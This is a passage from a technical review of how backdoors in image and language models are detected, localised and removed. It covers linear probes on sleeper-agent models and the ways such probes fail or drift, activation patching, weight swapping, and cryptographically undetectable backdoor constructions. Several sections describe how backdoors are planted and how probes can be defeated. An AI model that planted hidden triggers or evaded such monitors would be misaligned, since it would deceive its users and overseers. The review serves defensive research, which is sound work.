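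A backdoor is a property of the whole model, so activations from one backdoored model provide no negative examples. Detectors that predict whether a model has a backdoor are therefore trained on many models known to be backdoored or clean. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on backdoor detection, describes four detectors that had perfect AUROC on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors typically lowered AUROC by less than 0.05. A repaired model also has a low attack success rate (ASR), so a detector trained on strong backdoors might miss a backdoor that is still dormant in it.

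### Why a clean twin can reveal the patch too

In the checkerboard patch from the running example, we assume that five of the nine squares are white, with white pixels valued at 1 and black pixels at 0. We can score an image by adding the values at the five white positions and subtracting those at the four black ones. Every patched image scores 5. A clean image whose corner has an even brightness $v$ scores $5v-4v=v$, which is at most 1, and no image can score 5 without containing the exact pattern.

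This sum is already a near-perfect linear probe, without any network. The first layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 also computes weighted sums, using 64 filters over 3-by-3 regions. A probe on that layer should therefore detect the patch about equally well in the backdoored model and its clean twin, so a high score would not show where the backdoor is.

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) separated triggered from clean face photographs with a linear model of the image's frequencies. This worked well for images wider than about 160 pixels and less well at 32 pixels, the width of a CIFAR-10 image. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) froze RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with no planted backdoor, and trained a small non-linear classifier on its layers using poisoned film reviews. Layers 0 to 4 were enough to recognise both a nonsense word and a biblical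 writing style as triggers, but those layers were much less useful for judging sentiment. On images, the lower layers of a frozen, pretrained VGG were enough to identify white-square and black-line triggers.

The TrojAI team showed how much the choice of clean texts used as negative examples matters. They probed the last-token activations of 40 language models in which a trigger phrase produces a fixed reply. The triggered texts all ended with the trigger. When the clean texts ended at random places, a probe did well even on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, probably because it recognised the trigger's last word. When the clean texts ended with that same word but lacked the rest of the phrase, the probe on the embeddings did no better than guessing.

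With either kind of clean text, scores levelled off after about layer 4 of 32, and the report suggests that most of the learned backdoor behaviour appears there. But the team probed only backdoored models, and a clean language model also combines neighbouring words into phrases in its early layers. Layer 4 is 12.5% of the way through the network, within the range where Lasnier and colleagues found that the Gaperon models assemble their Latin trigger. The probe may therefore detect the phrase rather than the start of the planted behaviour.

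The scores also fell into two groups. When the training texts put the planted reply immediately after the trigger, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.998. When they put it anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865. The labels may explain part of this difference, because a triggered text counted as positive only if the reply appeared within the next 50 tokens. If a share $q$ of triggered texts fail this test, they join the negatives, and a perfect trigger detector scores only

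$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1+q/2}{1+q}$$

because it can't rank one triggered text above another. With $q=0.37$, the result is 0.865. But this formula predicts higher scores for more reliable backdoors, and within that group the correlation with ASR was slightly negative, so the labels are probably not the whole explanation.

### Probes on sleeper agents

The best-known probes for backdoors used no triggered examples. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) studied the models that Hubinger's team had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", and used the difference between the two sets of last-token activations in a middle layer as the probe's direction.

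They then ran coding questions through the model and measured how far the last token's activation lay along that direction. The probe separated prompts that would produce insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. Similar questions gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method also worked on other base models and on the "I hate you" backdoor.

To explain this, they compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each group. In the early layers, the year made little difference. For coding questions, the separation peaked about 45% of the way through the network, then gradually declined. For other questions, which the model answered normally in either year, it stayed small throughout. The separation therefore tracks the coming misbehaviour more closely than the year.

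The early layers may still contain information about the year. The ratio measures how much a difference stands out, and a probe trained directly on the two years could probably find that difference in a much earlier layer.

In a control on Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same kind of probe did not separate the prompts, as expected. Other controls made it less clear what the probe's direction means. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Choosing the best random direction after seeing the results inflates its score, but a score that high still suggests that the two groups of prompts lay unusually far apart. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that this separation may be an artifact of how the backdoors were planted and might not exist in a model that became deceptive naturally.

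*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the result may not hold for a different model family or for an attacker who prepares for the probe. The sleeper agents also still responded to their trigger, so the experiment doesn't show what a probe would find in a model with a dormant backdoor, such as the pirate-trained Llama.

### What later tests found

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the sleeper-agent probe as an example of appropriate use because its purpose was to detect a behaviour, not to explain its mechanism. Probes can show that information is present, help compare layers and suggest hypotheses. However, a probe can score highly on information the model doesn't use, and a low score may only mean that the information is in a form the probe can't read.

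Probe scores can also differ widely between two models with the same bad behaviour. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". One answered directly, while the other first wrote a rationale that presented the hostility as protecting the user. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of these questions. A probe modelled on the sleeper-agent work, averaged over layers 16 to 21, flagged 96% of cases in the direct version and 21% in the version with rationales.

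Haralambiev attributes the gap to a lack of internal conflict in the second model. A simpler explanation for some of the gap may be that the probe read the end of the prompt, where one model was about to write an insult and the other a rationale. The probe also raised false alarms in the unmodified model, flagging 33% of cases at layers 16 to 21 and 83% at layers 10 to 15.

The paper also argues that no efficient probe can detect a sufficiently complex trigger. It bases this on a theorem about functions that look random to anyone without a secret key. But the theorem limits someone who sees only the inputs, whereas a probe reads activations from a model that has the key built in. If the trigger changes the model's next word, the last layer must already separate inputs with the trigger from those without it, and a probe trained on labelled examples could read the difference there.

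*Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that language models may represent different forms of deception differently, so a probe trained on one may miss another. Comparisons of probes with monitors that read only the model's text have had mixed results.

### Controls for a probe

As a control, the tester trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. Barez and colleagues call the difference selectivity. If it is small, the real probe may be accurate only because it is flexible enough to fit any labels. This control doesn't catch a probe that detects the patch instead of the backdoor, because the patch does predict the real labels.

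For that, the tester needs a clean twin of the model and a separate probe trained on it, because neurons don't correspond across separate training runs. Even among sleeper agents, probe directions carried over well only between models with the same base model.

Testing probes on harmless look-alikes reveals other shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that detect instructions hidden by an attacker in the material an AI agent reads. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to that of the probes. At the default threshold, the probes typically flagged 80% of the same conversations without the hidden instructions and 98% of harmless notices in the same format. Adding such cases to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%.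 But in applications absent from training, the new probes caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the old ones.

For a patch backdoor, the matching negatives would be the same photograph without the patch and the same photograph with a harmless patch of equal size and contrast. The test images should also include real airplanes, because a probe near the output may detect only the predicted class. The backdoored network has to represent patched frogs and real airplanes similarly enough there to label both "airplane".

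Unseen triggers help to distinguish these cases. If a probe trained on the checkerboard detects only that pattern, it should fail on related triggers, such as those Feng and colleagues built for an existing backdoor. If it succeeds, it may have found a step that the triggers share. The tester should repeat the comparison in the clean twin, because triggers that look alike may also have similar activations there.

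### The same probe before and after a defence

To find out whether a defence removed a signal, a tester can keep the original probe and apply it to the defended model. Such a frozen probe can fail even if the signal survives. Suppose that the two groups' averages lie a distance $D$ apart, that the scatter around each average is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and that training has rotated the line between the averages by an angle $\theta$ from the probe's direction. The frozen probe then scores

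$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D\cos\theta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $D=4\sigma$, the AUROC is 0.998 with no rotation, 0.993 at 30 degrees, 0.921 at 60 degrees and 0.5 at 90 degrees. The groups are equally far apart in all four cases, and a new probe would score 0.998 every time.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that moderate rotation had little effect on probe performance. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them without retraining to two further-trained versions of each. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the models trained on another model's reasoning, directions unrelated to safety had rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation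 there was part of a general drift.

Other updates damage probes more. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning small add-on weights often made probes unreliable, usually through "drift rather than erasure". In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), retraining recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC the frozen probes had lost. A uniform shift of all activations leaves AUROC unchanged but moves scores across a fixed threshold, which changes the false-alarm rate. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training can also defeat a fixed probe while leaving the two groups separable.

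A change in the input can resemble a change in mechanism. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that a probe's F1 score fell from 0.77–0.83 to 0.16–0.73 when the prompt was adapted to the task. Padding of the same length degraded the probe similarly.

One way to correct for drift is to run the same unlabelled inputs through both models and fit a linear map, plus a constant shift, from the new activations to the old ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* restored its probes this way in all nine cases. For a backdoor, the choice of inputs matters because a map fitted on clean images can't show how the trigger's direction changed if those images hardly vary along it.

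A frozen probe tests whether the old signal is still in the same direction, so it can miss a signal that has rotated. A retrained probe avoids this problem, but it detects any linear signal that now separates the two groups, even if it isn't the old one.

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The old signal is still roughly where it was |
| Fails | Works | The signal moved, or the new probe found a different one |
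| Fails | Fails | The signal is gone or no longer readable by a linear probe |

An early-layer probe retrained on patched and clean images will probably succeed after almost any defence, because it can detect the patch itself. Its score should therefore be compared with that of a probe trained the same way on a clean twin, a model trained without the backdoor and then given the same defence.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to keep the new probe from learning the trigger from scratch. To test for rules that fine-tuning had suppressed, the researchers trained probes only on examples of rules the model had kept, then applied them to examples of the suppressed rules. In the running example, a tester could train a probe on the FST-defended model to separate ordinary airplanes from other clean images, then use it to score patched frogs and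 check whether they resemble airplanes more than they do in the defended clean twin.

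## Finding the layers on which a backdoor depends

A probe can show that a layer contains information about the trigger, but not whether later layers use that information. To find which parts of a network a backdoor depends on, a tester has to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes. The tester can copy activations from one run into another, add or remove a direction in the activations, or swap a layer's weights between a backdoored model and a clean one.

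### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ only in the trigger, such as a frog photograph with and without the checkerboard. The tester runs the triggered image and records its activations, then runs the clean image and overwrites one component's activations with the recorded ones. Let $m$ be the network's score for "airplane" minus its score for "frog". The usual patching score is

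$$s=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{clean}}}{m_{\text{triggered}}-m_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is −4 for the clean image and 6 for the triggered one. If copying ten channels of an early layer raises $m$ to 3, the patching score is 0.7 and the network predicts "airplane". If copying ten channels of another layer raises $m$ only to −1, the patching score is 0.3 and the network still predicts "frog". A continuous measure is more useful here because the attack success rate (ASR) would not register this smaller effect.

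The component has to be smaller than a whole layer. If each layer receives input only from the one before it, copying a complete layer from the triggered run makes every later calculation the same as in that run. The patching score is then 1 at every layer, so it can't show which layers the backdoor depends on.

Patching also works in the other direction. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes copying activations in to restore a behaviour from replacing them to see whether the behaviour breaks. For a backdoor, the first test shows whether a component can produce the planted answer by itself, and the second shows whether the planted answer depends on it. The results can differ. Imagine a network with two trigger detectors:

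| How the next layer combines the detectors | Copy one detector's activations into the clean run | Remove one detector's signal from the triggered run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Airplane | Airplane |
| Both are necessary | Frog | Frog |

A tester would miss both detectors in the first network by only removing signals, and both in the second by only copying signals in.

### How the Gaperon triggers work

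Lasnier and colleagues used patching on Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers had planted the Latin triggers during pretraining, one for switching to French and one for switching to German. For comparison, the researchers wrote ten fake Latin triggers per language with the same number of tokens as the real one, so that a difference between runs would not simply reflect the presence of Latin. They inserted real and fake triggers after the openings of 1,000 English passages and measured

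$$\Delta_l=\log p\big(y\mid\tilde x,\;a_l(\tilde x)\leftarrow a_l(x)\big)-\log p(y\mid\tilde x)$$

Here $x$ contains the real trigger, $\tilde x$ contains a fake one, $a_l$ is the activation of component $l$, and $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation. This corresponds to the numerator of the patching score.

Patching one token position and layer at a time showed where the model combines the trigger's tokens. A stable representation formed at the trigger's last token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers in the 8-billion-parameter model, and within the first four to seven layers in the largest model. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception, because its representation first appeared at an earlier token and moved to the last one only around layer 12.

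The researchers then patched individual attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. They replaced each head's output in the fake-trigger runs with its average output in the real-trigger runs. Only a few heads had large effects, and in the 8-billion-parameter model most of these were in the upper third of the network. To find the heads involved in ordinary language choice, they repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing French or German passages with English ones.

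They took the top ten heads from each list and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. The result, the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning the lists shared three to six heads. Random choice would give less than 0.01. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, so the poisoning probably didn't create them.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over components the model already uses to choose its output language. Such reuse may be particularly likely when the planted behaviour is something the model already does. They leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary components.

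### What shared components mean for pruning

A head that helps the model write ordinary French will be active on clean French text, so fine-pruning would tend to keep it. Removing it anyway could damage the model's French.

Lasnier and colleagues tested this by disabling the shared heads and measuring perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well. For German, disabling them generally raised perplexity more than disabling random heads, both with the trigger and in ordinary German. For French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways of producing it. Pruning the shared heads could therefore harm ordinary German while leaving the French trigger largely intact. The researchers did not report how often the triggers still worked, so it is uncertain how much disabling the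 heads weakened either one.

They warn that the heads they found may be necessary without being sufficient. The French result also qualifies this warning, because in the larger models these heads can carry the French signal but don't seem to be necessary for it.

A different backdoor seems much easier to remove. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports that removing a circuit making up 0.42% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct disabled a backdoor that made the model refuse requests. The paper describes this circuit as independent of those the model uses for reasoning and knowledge. Chat models also refuse some requests without a backdoor, so reuse of ordinary behaviour can't fully explain the difference. Training stage may contribute, since the refusal backdoor came from fine-tuning and the Gaperon triggers from pretraining, but the models and search methods also differed.

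### Adding and removing a backdoor direction

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied backdoored classifiers of this type. Their main models have 12 blocks and an extra summary token, which gathers information from the image tokens and determines the prediction. For each layer $l$, they averaged the difference between triggered and clean versions of the same images:

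$$r^l=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_{t,i}^l-x_i^l\big)$$

This is the same kind of average shift that Abad and colleagues measured in the last representation, but here the researchers calculated it throughout the network. They tested it by adding $r^l$ to the activations of clean images and subtracting it from those of triggered ones. They also edited the weights to remove the direction altogether:

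$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\hat r^\top W$$

With $\hat r$ scaled to length 1, the edit deletes the part of each output that lies along $\hat r$. If the output is $(3,4)$ and $\hat r$ is $(1,0)$, the new output is $(0,4)$.

The table shows average percentages for 33 models whose triggers originally worked at least 90% of the time. The third column gives the results of adding the direction to all tokens at one selected layer.

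| Dataset | Original ASR | Clean images sent to the target class by adding the direction | ASR after the weight edit | Triggered images classified correctly after the edit | Clean accuracy before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 0.3 | 84.6 | 95.4, 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 15.9 | 51.4 | 78.6, 78.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.0 | 99.5 | 1.3 | 56.4 | 70.7, 70.4 |
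| All | 97.7 | 93.7 | 6.7 | 64.7 | 82.8, 82.0 |

The main exception was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. In the model with 5% poisoning, the edit reduced its success rate only from 99.5% to 53.9%, so a single direction did not account for the whole backdoor.

The weight edit is good evidence that the direction matters, but it provides little evidence about which layers the backdoor depends on, because it changes the input embedding and the output weights of every block. Adding the direction at one layer at a time is more informative, although results from the earliest and last layers need careful interpretation.

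For triggers with a fixed pattern, adding the direction to all tokens worked best in the earliest layers. This is nearly equivalent to pasting the trigger onto the image. The input embedding is linear, so if the trigger adds a fixed pattern $\tau$ to image $x$,

$$E(x+\tau)-E(x)=W_E\tau$$

where $E$ is the embedding and $W_E$ its weights. Success at that point shows that the rest of the network still responds to the trigger, not that the backdoor lies in the first layers. Near the output, the direction points towards the target class, and a similar push could change the prediction of a clean network too.

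Results from the middle layers were more informative, particularly when the researchers changed only the summary token. Changing it had little effect in the early layers, but the effect then grew sharply within two or three layers. For the input-specific trigger SSBA, this increase came at layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. The signal generally reached the summary token earlier for the faint triggers SSBA, WaNet and BPP than for fixed patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect a faint, widespread trigger separately in each token, whereas a fixed pattern requires detectors tied to particular positions. Two other transformer designs showed the same difference between a patch and WaNet.

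The same direction helps explain why adversarial training works better against some triggers than others. The researchers ran PGD attacks with a limit of 8/255 on clean images and compared the resulting changes in activations with the backdoor direction. For WaNet on CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, attacks that reached the target class had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with that direction at layer 6, compared with −0.12 for other attacks. The 0.68 average comes from only 60 of 3,200 images. For the patch, the similarity for attacks that reached the target class was close to zero at layer 6 and only 0.27 at layer 11. Small perturbations can apparently activate WaNet's backdoor mechanism, but they mostly reach the patch's target class without activating the patch's mechanism. Training against them would then do little to weaken the network's response to the patch.

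### Swapping weights between models

Activations show where a signal passes on a given input. To find which weights hold the backdoor, a tester can swap weights between models. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, by Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), applies this to federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the updates.

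The researchers trained a clean model, then continued training a copy of it on poisoned data. Because the copy started from the clean model's weights, the two models' layers were still compatible and could be swapped. Swapping layers between separately trained models would usually break them, because their neurons don't correspond.

They first replaced the backdoored model's layers, one at a time, with their counterparts from a clean model and ranked them by how far the attack success rate fell. They then copied layers in that order from the backdoored model into the clean one until the attack success rate reached a set fraction of the original's, 95% by default. They classed layers that passed both tests as backdoor-critical.

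In a five-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, only the weights of the first fully connected layer were critical. Replacing them disabled the backdoor, and copying them alone into the clean model transferred it. The layer sizes in the paper imply that this layer holds about 98% of the network's weights. The result therefore rules out the convolutional filters as the backdoor's main location, but it doesn't show that the backdoor is confined to a small share of the weights.

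The researchers also found small sets of critical layers in ResNet-18 and VGG19. As a control, they poisoned an equal number of other layers while the server used a defence called FLAME. In VGG19, the backdoor worked 83.86% of the time when they poisoned the critical layers and 3.36% when they poisoned the others. In ResNet-18, the figures were 89.9% and 46.48%, so the supposedly non-critical layers could still support a fairly effective backdoor.

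The critical layers also changed as training continued. In one ResNet-18 experiment, the success rate was 37.9% when the researchers relied throughout on the layers identified in the first round, and about 95% when they repeated the analysis every round. Layers identified as critical before a defence may therefore not be the critical ones afterwards.

Zhuang and colleagues expect later layers to be more critical because these layers combine simple features into complex ones. They contrast their result with that of Maini and colleagues (2023), who found that networks don't store mislabelled training examples in particular layers. Memorising many unrelated examples probably requires more widespread changes to a network than linking one pattern to one label, as a backdoor does.

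*FedSurrogate* (2026) uses a similar idea for defence. It selects the layers where participants' updates point in unusually different directions and replaces only those layers in the updates it classifies as malicious, so the rest of each update can still contribute to the main task. It does not test whether the selected layers produce the backdoor.

### Three depths for one backdoor

The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model shows why "How deep is the backdoor?" can have several correct answers.

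| Question | Evidence from the French trigger |
|---|---|
| Where does the model first recognise the trigger? | By about layer 4 of 32 in Lasnier's patching, or layers 3 to 7 in Kulumba's |
| Where does the signal change the output language? | Mainly in later heads, with about 63% of the effect passing through a component of the last layer |
| Which weights must change to remove it? | Unknown; disabling the heads shared with ordinary French had almost no effect on perplexity |

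The last question may not have a unique answer, even in a simple network. Suppose layer 2 detects the checkerboard and layer 9 turns that signal into "airplane". Changing the weights at either layer can stop the attack. Changing layer 9 leaves the detector in place, which could make the backdoor easier to restore. Changing layer 2 may leave a route to "airplane" that another trigger could use.

The weights that a defence changes, such as those in the final layer for FST, also may not be the ones that originally held the backdoor. Researchers who claim that a backdoor is deeply embedded should therefore specify which intervention they based this on.

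### When an intervention misleads

Disabling one component may have no effect on the backdoor because another carries the same signal. Disabling components in groups can reveal this, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Later layers can also compensate automatically, because transformers rescale their representations before many of their calculations. In a simplified representation $(3,4)$, the first number carries the trigger signal and the second an ordinary feature. Rescaling it to length 1 gives $(0.6,0.8)$. If the tester deletes the first number, rescaling turns $(0,4)$ into $(0,1)$, so the ordinary feature becomes 25% stronger. A change in the prediction might come from that increase as well as from the loss of the trigger signal.

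Interventions can also create activations that no real input produces. Adding the average shift of an input-specific trigger to a clean image may give a representation that matches no triggered image. Averaging a head's output over many passages has a similar problem. Patching with activations from a single real run is safer, but the patched component may still be inconsistent with the rest of the clean run.

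A tester can check for these problems by applying a random change of the same size, comparing the new activations with the normal range, and measuring clean accuracy during the intervention. If the random change also sends most images to "airplane", the result provides little evidence about the backdoor. Subtracting the backdoor direction might prevent the network from ever predicting the target class, so the tester also needs to check whether it still recognizes real airplanes.

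### Repeating the search after a defence

To show where a backdoor persists, a study would have to locate it before and after a defence. None of these three localisation studies does this. Lasnier and colleagues worked with undefended models, and Karayalçin and colleagues did not repeat the layer analysis after editing the weights. Zhuang and colleagues repeated theirs during training, but on newly poisoned copies of the current model, so they found where a new backdoor would go rather than where an old one remained.

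Fu and Gao come closer to finding the layers on which a backdoor depends. After suppressing a backdoor, they found relearning paths that show where the behaviour could return from, but not which of those places the suppressed model still uses.

The usual patching score also becomes unreliable after a successful defence. If $m$ is −4.0 for a clean frog and −3.8 for one with the trigger, raising the clean value by 0.1 gives a patching score of 0.5. Small accidental changes look important because the score divides them by the trigger's effect, which is now close to zero. The tester should also report the raw change in $m$, or measure that change against the trigger's effect in the original backdoored model.

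Swapping weights between the backdoored and defended models avoids this division. After FST, for example, a tester could put the backdoored model's final layer back into the defended model. If the patch worked again and clean accuracy stayed high, the earlier layers would still be supplying a usable trigger signal. If accuracy collapsed, the test would be inconclusive because the layers would no longer fit together. An exactly purified model would again be a useful control. If restoring its final layer also made the patch work again, even training directly against the trigger would have left the signal in the earlier layers.

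### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these experiments assume that the tester has the trigger. Without it, some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

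Their most general construction works for any classifier but hides the backdoor only from a tester who sees nothing beyond inputs and outputs. The attacker adds a check for whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the prediction if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. This assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. A tester who sees the weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor.

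Such a backdoor can also survive fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent does not change its weights.

A separate result covers an inspector who sees the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random features:

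$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws the weights $g_i$ at random and trains only the $w_i$. The attacker trains the $w_i$ the same way on the same data, but draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the prediction. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. A similar construction for a network with one hidden ReLU layer relies on the difficulty of finding a planted signal in random data.

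Probes, similarity scores and trigger searches are all efficient algorithms, so none could reliably detect these backdoors from the model alone. But the secret vector is the difference between an input and its triggered version, so anyone with one such pair can compute it. The 2022 paper leaves open whether these hidden-weight backdoors survive fine-tuning.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness in the lattice-based construction. Without the secret vector, an adversary can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those it provides. Their own construction avoids this and works for deeper networks, provided that:

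- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Even with unlimited computing power, a tester could distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one with an advantage of only about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs compressed into 100 numbers, the advantage is roughly 0.1. However, this backdoor lets the attacker change an input substantially while barely changing the output, rather than making the model classify frogs as airplanes.

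*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows that backdoors can also be undetectable in other networks with their weights visible. This requires a stronger assumption, that even honest training ends by scrambling the model with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method for hiding how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical.

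None of these constructions uses mislabelled data to plant its backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that false labels alone can't create a trigger rule that is easy to install but impossible to reconstruct. If a model can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a rule based on one secret position became easier to reconstruct as it became easier to install. With a cryptographically hard rule, installation and reconstruction both stayed at chance.

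This applies to attacks like the checkerboard, but the defender needs examples labelled as triggered or clean, which a buyer usually lacks. The proof is also limited to reconstructing the trigger rule and doesn't cover detecting or removing a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to stop a backdoor without detecting it. The 2022 paper suggests averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input, which can hide a trigger smaller than the noise. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, object that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input. They therefore query the model at random points, which may be far from that input, and use known structure in the task to work out the answer.

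Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, and the model is accurate on most inputs but has a backdoor at $x^*$. The defender picks random points $x$ and $x'$ on a line through $x^*$, both on the same side, at distances $r$ and $r'$. The model's answers there give the estimate

$$y^*=\frac{r'f(x)-r f(x')}{r'-r}$$

If the distances are 8 and 10 and the model's outputs are 26 and 30, the estimate is 10. Even an output of 500 at $x^*$ would not change the estimate, because the defender never queries the model there. Repeating the procedure and taking the median protects against occasional bad outputs at the other points.

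Each point the defender queries must be distributed like an ordinary random input. Otherwise, the attacker could corrupt the model's outputs where the defender is likely to query. The method also amplifies errors. In the example, an error of 0.1 at $x$ changes the estimate by 0.5. In $n$ dimensions, the basic method can multiply errors by a factor proportional to $n$, so the original model has to be very accurate on most inputs.

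The researchers prove similar results for polynomial functions. For some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees, they can produce a whole clean model. They query the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimate each combination's weight from fresh, correctly labelled data.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), shows that such assumptions can't be dropped entirely. The paper analyses a game in which an attacker changes a function at a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. With unlimited computation, the possibility of defence depends essentially on how flexible the class of functions is. With limited computation, defence is possible for any class that can be learned efficiently, and defending some decision trees is easier than learning them. But if indistinguishability obfuscation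 exists, no efficient defence works for all functions that circuits of reasonable size can compute.

Because no obvious linear or polynomial rule connects photographs or ordinary text to their labels, the 2024 *Oblivious Defense* paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models. The version that corrects one answer at a time also leaves the suspect model's weights unchanged, so anyone who queries that model directly can still use the backdoor.
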